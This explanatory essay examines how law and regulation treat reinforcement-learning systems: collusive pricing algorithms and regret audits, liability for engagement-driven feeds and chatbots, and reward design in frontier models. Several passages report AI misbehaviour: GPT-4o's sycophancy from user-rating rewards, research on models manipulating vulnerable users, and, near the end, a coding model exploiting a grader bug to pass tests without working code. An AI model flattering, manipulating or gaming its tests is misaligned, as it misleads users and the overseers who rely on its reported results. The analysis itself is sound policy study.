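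Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at those with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted it. If the software only helped stations forecast demand or cut costs, a station without competitors should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase at 28% where both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software, and found no change where only one had. According to Frick, the later version shows a rise of almost a third.

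The increase built up over a couple of years, as it might if the software were learning. But nobody outside the firms knows what the software does, or whether it uses RL. A fixed rule that matches any price cut within minutes could also discourage stations from cutting prices. The study is much better evidence that pricing software can raise prices than that Q-learning can.

### What the law requires

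US antitrust law punishes agreements, but high prices by themselves are legal. The 2022 Berkeley white paper linked antitrust to RL because a single system might come to control a whole market. Pricing algorithms raise a different problem, because several systems may coordinate without anything a court would call an agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that US courts now require evidence of an express agreement, and treat firms that merely anticipate each other's moves as acting lawfully. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, gave one practical reason in 1988, when he wrote that parallel pricing is undesirable but that courts could hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

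The government's best-known case about pricing software therefore concerned shared information. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords were using the software to share confidential data and align their rents (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*). RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. Under the proposed consent decree, the software could not use competing landlords' nonpublic data when recommending a rent, and could train on such data only once it was at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to redesign features that held back rent reductions and accept a monitor.

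These terms restrict what the software can observe and a few of its rules, but they don't restrict its objective or its use of public information. The sellers in the 2020 experiment used only each other's posted prices, which any shopper can see, and needed to store them for just one round.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Using one is illegal if it forms part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A system that a shop trains for itself doesn't meet the definition, since nobody else uses it. If a vendor sells the same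 trained system to every shop, that system may meet the definition, but a plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

New York's law applies only to housing but goes further. Since December 2025 it has barred landlords from setting rents with software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends terms. The law has no exception for public data, so it might cover a landlord's private system that gathers rivals' advertised rents. It would not cover a system that used only the landlord's own vacancies and profits. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that advice based on public information is protected speech.

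EU competition law also depends on an agreement or some other form of coordination between firms. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission said that a firm is as responsible for its pricing algorithm as for an employee. On that view, firms in a cartel can't escape liability by blaming their software, but firms whose algorithms independently learn to keep prices high still don't count as a cartel.

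Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object to this whole approach. They prove that, in some games, two systems from a broad class of good learning algorithms cannot avoid picking up useful information about each other as they play. A law that banned every implicit exchange of information would therefore also ban systems that learn to compete. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns worst cases. They also describe the California and New York laws as complete bans on algorithms, but both are narrower. Their argument is stronger against any future law that tried to cover independent learners by forbidding them to react to each other.

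### Banning certain algorithms

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed the more direct approach of prohibiting pricing algorithms with properties known to support collusion. Courts look for messages between firms because they can't read a manager's mind, but an expert can examine an algorithm. Under Harrington's proposal, regulators would look for the prohibited properties by reading the code or by feeding the algorithm invented market data and watching its prices.

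Hartline and colleagues doubt that either method would work well. Reading code requires experts, who are scarce, and may expose trade secrets, and it is hard to tell from a neural network's weights how it will behave. Tests with invented data can cover only a tiny share of the situations an algorithm will meet, and a firm could hide collusive behaviour from them, as Volkswagen hid its cars' true emissions.

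The October 2026 audit adds two difficulties. A ban on algorithms that respond to a price cut with a cut of their own would also catch competitive sellers, and the sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained responded to price rises in the same way. A laboratory test of one seller's algorithm could also mislead the regulator. The trained sellers had an average price index of only 0.16 against nine scripted opponents, so a system that charges high prices alongside its usual rival could look nearly competitive in the test. The regulator would need to obtain both firms' systems and run them together.

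### A test based on regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose judging a seller by the prices it has charged. They assume that a competing seller picks the most profitable price given what its rivals charge. If a seller keeps charging a price of 4 when 3 would have earned more, it is either bad at pricing or holding back from competition.

Their measure is calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, the regulator finds the single replacement that would have earned the most over all the rounds with that price, while rivals' prices and customers stay as they were. In symbols,

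$$R=\max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_t\big(\sigma(p_t)\big)-u_t(p_t)\Big]$$

where $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $u_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned in that round, and $\sigma$ is a rule that swaps each price for another. A seller is competitive by this definition if $R$ shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

Here is an invented record of six rounds in the market with sixty customers. In the last two rounds, customers will pay no more than 2, and the seller knows this.

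| Rounds | Own price | Rival's price | Profit | Profit at 1 | Profit at 2 | Profit at 3 | Profit at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 (busy) | 4 | 4 | 120 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| 5 and 6 (quiet) | 2 | 4 | 120 | 60 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The seller would have earned 60 more in each of four rounds by charging a price of 3 instead of 4. In the two quiet rounds, it could not have done better than its price of 2. The calibrated regret is therefore $(4\times60+2\times0)/6=40$ per round, a third of what the seller earns.

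A simpler measure would compare the seller's total with the best single price for all six rounds. The seller made 720, and charging either 2 or 3 throughout would have made the same, so by this measure it has nothing to regret. Its skilful pricing in the quiet rounds made up for what it lost through restraint in the busy ones. Hartline and colleagues use a similar example to argue for the calibrated version. In their 2025 paper, they show that the simpler test can miss high prices even when no seller has inside knowledge of demand.

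### What a seller would have to keep

A regulator can't fill in the last four columns of that table from ordinary sales data, because nobody knows what a seller would have sold at a price it didn't charge. The test therefore requires the algorithm to choose prices partly at random. In each round it assigns a probability to every price, draws a price using those probabilities, and records the probabilities, the price and the quantity sold. The seller doesn't hand over its code or any information about its rivals.

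The regulator then weights each sale by how unlikely its price was. If the seller charges 3 with a probability of 0.2% and sells 60 units, that round counts as $60/0.002=30{,}000$ units at a price of 3, and every round at another price counts as zero. The average comes out right, but the individual figures swing wildly, so the regulator needs a very long record. With $k$ possible prices, a highest price of $\bar p$, a minimum probability $m$ for each price, a regret target $\bar r$ and an error rate $\eta$, the number of rounds that is sure to be enough is roughly

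$$T=2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\eta}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\bar r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{m}+1\right)^{2}$$

With five prices, a target of 5% of the highest price, an error rate of 5%, and random prices in 1% of rounds (so that $m=0.002$), the formula gives about 35 billion rounds. If each customer is a round, a website with a thousand customers a second would reach that number in 13 months, but a petrol station would never have enough customers. The formula covers the worst case, so less data may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues recommend the test mainly for online markets with very many transactions.

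A refined version of the test requires less randomness in prices, because a seller may have harmless reasons never to charge certain prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. For any price the seller hasn't tried, the regulator assumes the highest sales consistent with the record. This can make a seller that always charges the same price look worse than it is, so it still has a reason to experiment.

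### What it would do to the choice of algorithm

In a review of the field, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) points out that researchers already have algorithms with vanishing calibrated regret and a standard way to convert other algorithms into this kind. To collect the data for an audit, a firm could make any of these algorithms choose a random price in a small share of rounds. Hartline and colleagues conclude that a regulator could require every seller to pass the audit without causing much hardship.

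However, the firm could no longer use a patient algorithm. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so it ignores any price war that a cut would start. In the market with sixty customers, a seller with $\gamma=0.95$ is right to keep its price at 4 if its rival would retaliate, but it has a regret of 60 in every round. In effect, the test therefore limits how far ahead a seller can plan, although the regulator never sees the reward. Hartline and colleagues intend this, because they regard far-sighted restraint as collusive. But this is close to the order that Breyer thought no court could give, so a legislature would probably have to write the limit into law.

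Training a seller to be myopic would not be a safe substitute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite simulations in which Q-learners with the shortest possible horizon also ended up with high prices, because they had learned too little about the alternatives. Those sellers would fail the regret test.

### Where the test fails

The most serious weakness is that the regulator may not know the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues give the seller the benefit of the doubt, and use whichever cost in a plausible range makes its regret lowest. In the six-round record, if each unit costs $c$, swapping 4 for 3 in a busy round gains

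$$60(3-c)-30(4-c)=60-30c$$

With a true cost of zero, the regret is 40 per round. If the regulator thinks the cost could be as high as 1, the regret falls to 20. If it could be 2, the regret is zero and the seller passes. A seller can pass this way without deceiving the regulator. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning sellers that knew their true costs and settled on high prices, and those prices looked competitive for a firm with higher costs. They suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, which would bring back much of the case-by-case work the test was meant to avoid.

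The test also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout the record, which suits software subscriptions better than petrol, whose wholesale price changes all the time. A seller that is bad at pricing will also fail the test, even if it hasn't colluded. Hartline and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because firms buy pricing software to make money and good algorithms are available. But a small shop that got a poor product from a vendor might reasonably feel that it had done nothing wrong.

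Other researchers, whom Hartline and colleagues cite, have shown that one seller can lead a rival to charge high prices even if the rival's own calibrated regret vanishes. The reply is that the first seller would fail the test, but this works only if the first seller has to take it. A law confined to algorithms would not cover a shopkeeper who sets a high price by hand and leaves it there while a rival's audited algorithm learns to charge slightly less.

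## Liability for feeds and chatbots trained to hold attention

A regulator who tests pricing software for regret has to estimate each seller's costs. Under liability rules, the firm makes that kind of estimate itself. If courts make a firm pay for the harm its product causes, it has a reason to work out which design would cause less harm.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave four conditions under which liability works better than rules fixed in advance: the firm knows more about the risk than a regulator would, it can pay for all the harm it might cause, its victims are likely to sue, and lawsuits cost less than running a system of rules.

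Large platforms easily meet the first condition, because they can test a new ranking on millions of users, and they can also pay damages. But a teenager who sleeps badly and feels low can rarely tell how much a feed had to do with it, so many victims will never sue. Liability usually saves money because courts act only after someone is hurt, but it may not here. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, counts more than 3,000 cases in a coordinated California proceeding and another 3,000 in federal court. The first trial took over six weeks. Shavell thought it was often best to use liability and regulation together, since neither meets every condition.

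### The negligence formula and the choice of reward

Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. A precaution is due when

$$B<P\times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of that harm.

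Suppose the owner of the video app can add a small or a large regret penalty to a reward based on minutes watched. The figures below are invented and cover one user for one year. A serious injury counts as a loss of $100,000.

| Reward | Revenue lost | Serious injuries per 10,000 users | Expected harm per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes only | $0 | 3 | $30 |
| Minutes with small penalty | $4 | 1.4 | $14 |
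| Minutes with large penalty | $12 | 0.8 | $8 |

Adding the small penalty to minutes alone costs $4 and prevents $16 of harm, so a firm that refuses to add it is negligent. Replacing the small penalty with the large one costs another $8 and prevents only $6 of harm, so a firm with the small penalty has taken enough care, although some of its users still get hurt and collect nothing. Under strict liability, the firm would have to compensate them, but it would still choose the small penalty because its total cost would be $18, compared with $30 for minutes alone and $20 for the large penalty.

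Both rules depend on victims collecting damages. Under strict liability, if only a share $q$ of victims collect, the firm's costs are $30q$ without the penalty and $4+14q$ with it, so it adds the penalty only when $q$ exceeds 25%. Punitive damages that double every award lower the threshold to 12.5%.

A court will see a table like this one only if the firm has run the experiments and kept the results. Even without one, plaintiffs can point to designs that already exist. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that platforms can optimise their feeds for long-term user value, and that today's default feeds and chronological feeds are not the only options.

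### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury became the first in the United States to decide a social media addiction case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that addiction to them worsened her depression. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors found Meta and YouTube had been negligent, knew their platforms' design or operation was likely to be dangerous for minors, and had failed to warn of the danger. The jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

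The claim was legally one of negligence, though people often call it a design-defect case. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected the product liability claims in 2023 because she did not consider the platforms to be products. The plaintiff blamed features including infinite scroll, notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube*. Jurors had to ignore the content she saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

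Much of the trial concerned whether time spent on Instagram is a good measure of its value to users. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury internal milestones under which the average user's time on Instagram would grow from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable. Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they are addicted. Zuckerberg conceded that this could be true but said it didn't apply here. In reinforcement learning terms, this is an argument about a misspecified reward.

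An older document showed a goal of increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, according to WYSU (2026). Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, reports that insiders described the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". Most of the documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, and Zuckerberg testified that he had since stopped giving teams goals for time spent. But in a 2022 performance review, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described his main goal as cultural relevance, measured by time and sharing, particularly among teenagers.

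These documents are good evidence that Meta pursued time spent and knew of possible harm. An internal paper on young people referred to "known negative effects" of more screen time, including disrupted sleep. The documents are weaker evidence about the ranking system's reward, because a company can stop giving its staff targets for time spent and still rank posts by predicted engagement. The jury judged the design as a whole, and the reported findings don't identify any weight or prediction that Meta should have changed.

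Zuckerberg also testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. Under Hand's formula, this counts against Meta because it suggests that a safer feed for teenagers would cost the company little, though he probably meant it to show that Meta had little motive to addict them. The long-run cost may be higher, since a 2018 presentation that Luciano-Adams describes found that people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20.

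On 9 June, Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (quoted in Insurance Journal). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026), and so did YouTube (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

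Meta's share of the award, $4.2 million, is about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The verdict matters because it might predict the outcomes of other cases. Courts pick a few representative "bellwether" trials to learn how often plaintiffs would win and what each case is worth, which are roughly the share $q$ and the loss $L$ in the example above. But since March, the defendants have mostly settled. The second Los Angeles test case ended in July when the plaintiff dropped his claim against Meta after the other companies had settled. The first federal case by a school district settled in May, and the Tech Oversight Project (2026) lists the next for January 2027. In October and early November, all four companies settled with two more teenagers, and Snap did so on the day opening statements were due. The terms are confidential, and the law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that such settlements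 leave everyone without the data the trials were meant to produce.

### What the states' lawsuits changed

Private plaintiffs mainly win money. State attorneys general can also ask for changes to a product, and they obtained many more of them.

| Case | Money | Changes for teenagers | Ranking algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K.G.M., March 2026 | $6 million | None ordered | Unchanged |
| New Mexico v. Meta, 2026 | $375 million in penalties, $567 million for a fund | Limit of 90 hours a month; better detection of children under 13 | Judge declined to order changes |
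| 52 attorneys general and Meta, August 2026 | $12 billion, up to $17.1 billion | Limit of two hours a day; no access at night | Optional chronological feed |

A New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state law, and a judge then decided on the remedies, which included a monthly limit, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026). The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that the judge would not order changes to the algorithms because they might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta said it would appeal.

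The larger settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, after less than ten days. About $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The guaranteed $12 billion is spread over ten years. That is $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

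The digital-rights group EFF (2026) quotes many of the settlement's terms. Teenagers cannot use Instagram or Facebook between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messages. They can spend at most two hours a day on the two apps combined, with pauses after 60 and 90 minutes. Parents can loosen these limits if the teenager links an account to theirs. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow and turn off autoplay, but they have to change these settings themselves. The settlement does not change infinite scroll or the default ranking.

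The time limit still protects the heaviest users. Once a teenager has reached two hours, making the feed more gripping brings no extra minutes-based reward that day. The limit does much less for everyone else. Meta's own milestone for the average Instagram user, across all ages, was 46 minutes a day, far below the limit.

Videos of 22 minutes or longer don't count towards the two-hour limit, so a system that maximises total minutes could learn to show more of them to teenagers approaching it. The negotiators anticipated part of this problem and excluded artificially prolonged videos from the exemption, but a genuine 22-minute video can hold attention just as well.

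An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the audit reports will probably stay confidential. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wants independent measurements of the harm teenagers experience. Without them, the auditor could confirm that the night-time block works, but nobody would learn whether teenagers sleep more.

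### Chatbots and the deaths of young users

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a social feed chooses among other people's posts, so a chatbot's maker has more trouble blaming someone else for the content. The maker can also train those replies directly on users' reactions. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, trained a reward model on signs of engagement and used it to reject low-scoring replies. The reward did not distinguish between a lonely user who feels better and one who can't stop. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

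Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed chatbots that drew him into a harmful dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle this case and several other families' cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbots were defective.

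The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o and designed it to encourage emotional dependence. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI had a useful oversight metric but no rule for acting on it. OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. The company had separately acknowledged that its safety training can become less reliable in long conversations. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The Raines' case had not reached trial by early 2026.

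### How user ratings made GPT-4o flatter people

Two weeks after Raine's death, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, endorsed users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update can't have contributed to his death, but it shows how a reward can produce the kind of behaviour his parents complain about.

OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models partly by RL, with rewards from several sources. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of users and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

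A second reward can do this. In a hypothetical case, a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can reply frankly or with flattery.

| Reply | Main reward | User rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frank | 8 | 5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 |

Suppose a frank reply earns a main reward of 8 and a user rating of 5, while a flattering reply earns 6 and 9. If the total is the main reward plus $w$ times the user rating, the frank reply scores $8+5w$ and the flattering one $6+9w$. The flattering reply scores higher whenever $w$ is above 0.5, although nobody has changed the main reward or asked for flattery.

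The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway, which it later said was the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April 2025. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release, even when other results look good.

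A court would ask whether the error was foreseeable, and published research makes that fairly easy to answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and that models trained on such preferences learn to flatter. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested a design closer to OpenAI's, using RL to train models on simulated users' feedback. It found that a model could learn to manipulate the 2% of users who were vulnerable while behaving normally with the rest, which an average rating would hardly have shown.

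Testing for sycophancy and delaying the release by a few days would also have been a small burden compared with the risk to hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI would have found the release hard to defend under Hand's formula, though anyone suing would still have had to prove an injury from the few days it was live.

Legal pressure probably had little to do with the quick rollback, because users had made the fault public within hours. But customers don't always push for safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers.

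### The EU's new product liability law

Suing may soon be easier in Europe. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so claimants must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider, among other things, the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so arguing that the system learned the behaviour by itself is a poor defence. Compensation covers death, physical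 injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which could include diagnosed depression but not ordinary regret. The directive does not treat information itself as a product, so platforms could argue that a harmful video is information even if the software that chose it is a product.

Suppose parents in Lyon claim that a video app caused their daughter's depression. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a French court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its reward weights and experiments, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the parents only need to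 show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A company can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. The defence would be harder to use for a reward built on user ratings, because published papers have linked such rewards to sycophancy.

An app released before the directive applies can still come under it later, because a substantial modification can make a product count as new from the date of the change. According to the recitals, an update or continued learning can be such a modification. Retraining on last month's data would probably not be enough, but a new objective that changed the risks might well be. A company could therefore bring an app from 2020 under the new law by changing its reward in 2027.

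In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault, for example after discrimination by a hiring tool. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Such claims still depend on each country's own law.

### Does liability change how firms design products?

Among American manufacturers of other products, moderate liability costs went with more spending on research and very high costs with less, according to Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). The average level of liability went with 15% higher research intensity. One possible explanation is that firms invest in safer designs to avoid lawsuits but abandon a product when the lawsuits become too expensive.

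Liability risk can also discourage innovation at companies that nobody has sued. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studied a sudden rise in the legal risk for American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Patenting of implants fell sharply because implant makers depended on those suppliers. A small company that builds a tutoring app on someone else's language model could face a similar problem if the model's supplier stopped serving children.

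Evidence on safety is less encouraging for supporters of liability. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Rubin and Shepherd found that most of the American state limits on liability they studied were associated with fewer accidental deaths, perhaps because medicines and safety equipment became cheaper. The result is not decisive, because states that limited liability may have differed in other ways. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that liability adds little for widely sold products, because regulation and the fear of losing customers already push manufacturers to make them safe. Their argument fits the GPT-4o update, which users noticed at once, but it fits feeds much less well, because few users can tell that they would have slept more if the feed had been trained with a slightly different reward.

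Companies have changed their designs since the lawsuits began. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. Meta accepted its time limits while a jury was hearing evidence. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for child safety, credits both that evidence and a bill pending in California. Regulators were also investigating chatbots, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to liability. All these measures limit who can use a product or for how long. None of the companies has announced that it changed a training objective because of a lawsuit.

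Insurers could push for such changes by charging less for a chatbot whose maker tests it for sycophancy. Many have instead moved to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional wording for January 2026 that lets general liability policies exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer AI exclusions. Insurers have reason to be cautious, because one faulty update can injure thousands of customers at once, whereas car crashes are mostly independent of each other. A company without insurance has more reason to be careful, because it must pay any damages itself, but its victims may collect nothing. Some specialist insurers have begun to cover AI failures after testing a customer's system, which might do more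 to improve design if enough companies bought the cover.

### Objections

Causation is the defendants' best argument. Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos. But K.G.M. only had to show that the platforms were a "substantial factor" in her harm. Her heaviest recorded day on Instagram, 16 hours, made that claim more believable.

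Most plaintiffs will find causation harder to prove. Suppose 10% of teenagers would be depressed anyway and a feed raises the figure to 13%. The feed then causes 3 in every 13 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular teenager's depression is about 23%. The firm would pay nothing if courts required proof that the feed more likely than not made the difference, but it would pay for more than four times the harm it caused if jurors found the feed a substantial factor in every case. Making the firm pay each depressed teenager 23% of their loss would give it the right incentive. Courts seldom do this, and they would need an estimate of the increase in depression that only the platform's own experiments are likely to provide.

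The companies' free-speech objection is weaker for notifications or autoplay than for ranking. Kuhl held that the design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of what she watched. But the harm depends partly on what the algorithm selects, since an endless feed of dull material would addict nobody. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, held in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims treating algorithms that promote addictive engagement as a product defect. Damages also raise a free-speech problem, even though they leave a platform free to keep its algorithm and pay. American courts have recognised since 1964, in libel law, that the fear of damages can silence speech as effectively as a ban. EFF objects to the settlement on related grounds, because Meta has given up constitutional defences it could have used over what teenagers may see and now has to estimate the age of every user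 in the states that signed.

Some firms can't pay for all the harm they might cause. If a start-up worth $20 million has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, the expected harm is $5 million, but the start-up can lose at most $20 million, so its own expected loss is $200,000. It will skip a $1 million precaution that would remove the risk entirely. Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, and it works for cars. It would be hard to require for chatbots while insurers are excluding them from coverage, so the case for a licence or a rule fixed in advance is stronger for small companies.

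The last objection bears most directly on reward design. Lanier built much of his case from Meta's own records, and other firms will have noticed. During the Oakland trial, a lawyer asked Mosseri about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*. The judge also raised concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. A firm that expects to be sued has a reason to conduct its research through lawyers or to avoid doing the research at all.

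The EU's presumption of defect penalizes a firm that withholds evidence, but it has less effect on a firm that never ran the experiment. A duty to test would help, because a missing result would itself be a breach. In American law, plaintiffs generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the maker was negligent, so that makers don't put off repairs for fear of a lawsuit. Legislators could protect the rejected designs listed in a Reward Report in the same way, provided the company acted on what it found. The protection would have to end when the company knew a reward was hurting people and kept it, because otherwise it would have excluded much of the evidence that K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury.

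## Frontier language models: testing before release and outside auditors

Families can sue a chatbot's maker only after someone has been hurt, but governments have started to examine the most capable language models, which the industry calls frontier models, before the public can use them. Most of these reviews cover the finished model, although developers shape much of its behaviour through RL, using rewards that few outsiders see.

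### Two sources of reward

When developers train a language model with RL, an action is a reply or one step in a longer task. The reward comes mainly from two sources.

The older source is human preference. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Under the usual assumption, people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

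$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two replies' scores. If people pick A 73% of the time, A should score one point more than B. The language model then learns to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text. A high score means that people would probably like the reply, which is how user ratings led GPT-4o to flatter people.

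The newer source of reward is an automatic grader, which compares a mathematics answer with the known solution, runs tests on code, or checks whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has completed its task. Graders are inexpensive, and flattery doesn't raise the scores they give. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it relied on them for reasoning tasks because large-scale RL tends to exploit reward models. Leading American developers publish less detail, but they also use RL on mathematics, code and agent tasks.

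DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt's score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model tries a hard programming problem eight times. Seven honest attempts fail, and one passes the tests without solving the problem. The grader gives the cheating attempt 1 and the others 0, so the cheating attempt scores 2.65 and each honest failure scores −0.38. On an easier problem, where four honest attempts also pass, the cheating attempt scores only 0.77, the same as each honest success. Training with a flawed grader therefore increases cheating fastest on problems the model can't yet solve, which are the ones developers most want to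 train on.

### A bug in OpenAI's grader

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI was training a model on coding tasks. A bug in the grader let programs pass if they quit before all the tests had run, and in many tasks the model learned to exploit the bug instead of writing the requested code. The engineers had used passing tests as a proxy for working code, so the bug led them to unintentionally reward programs that passed without working.

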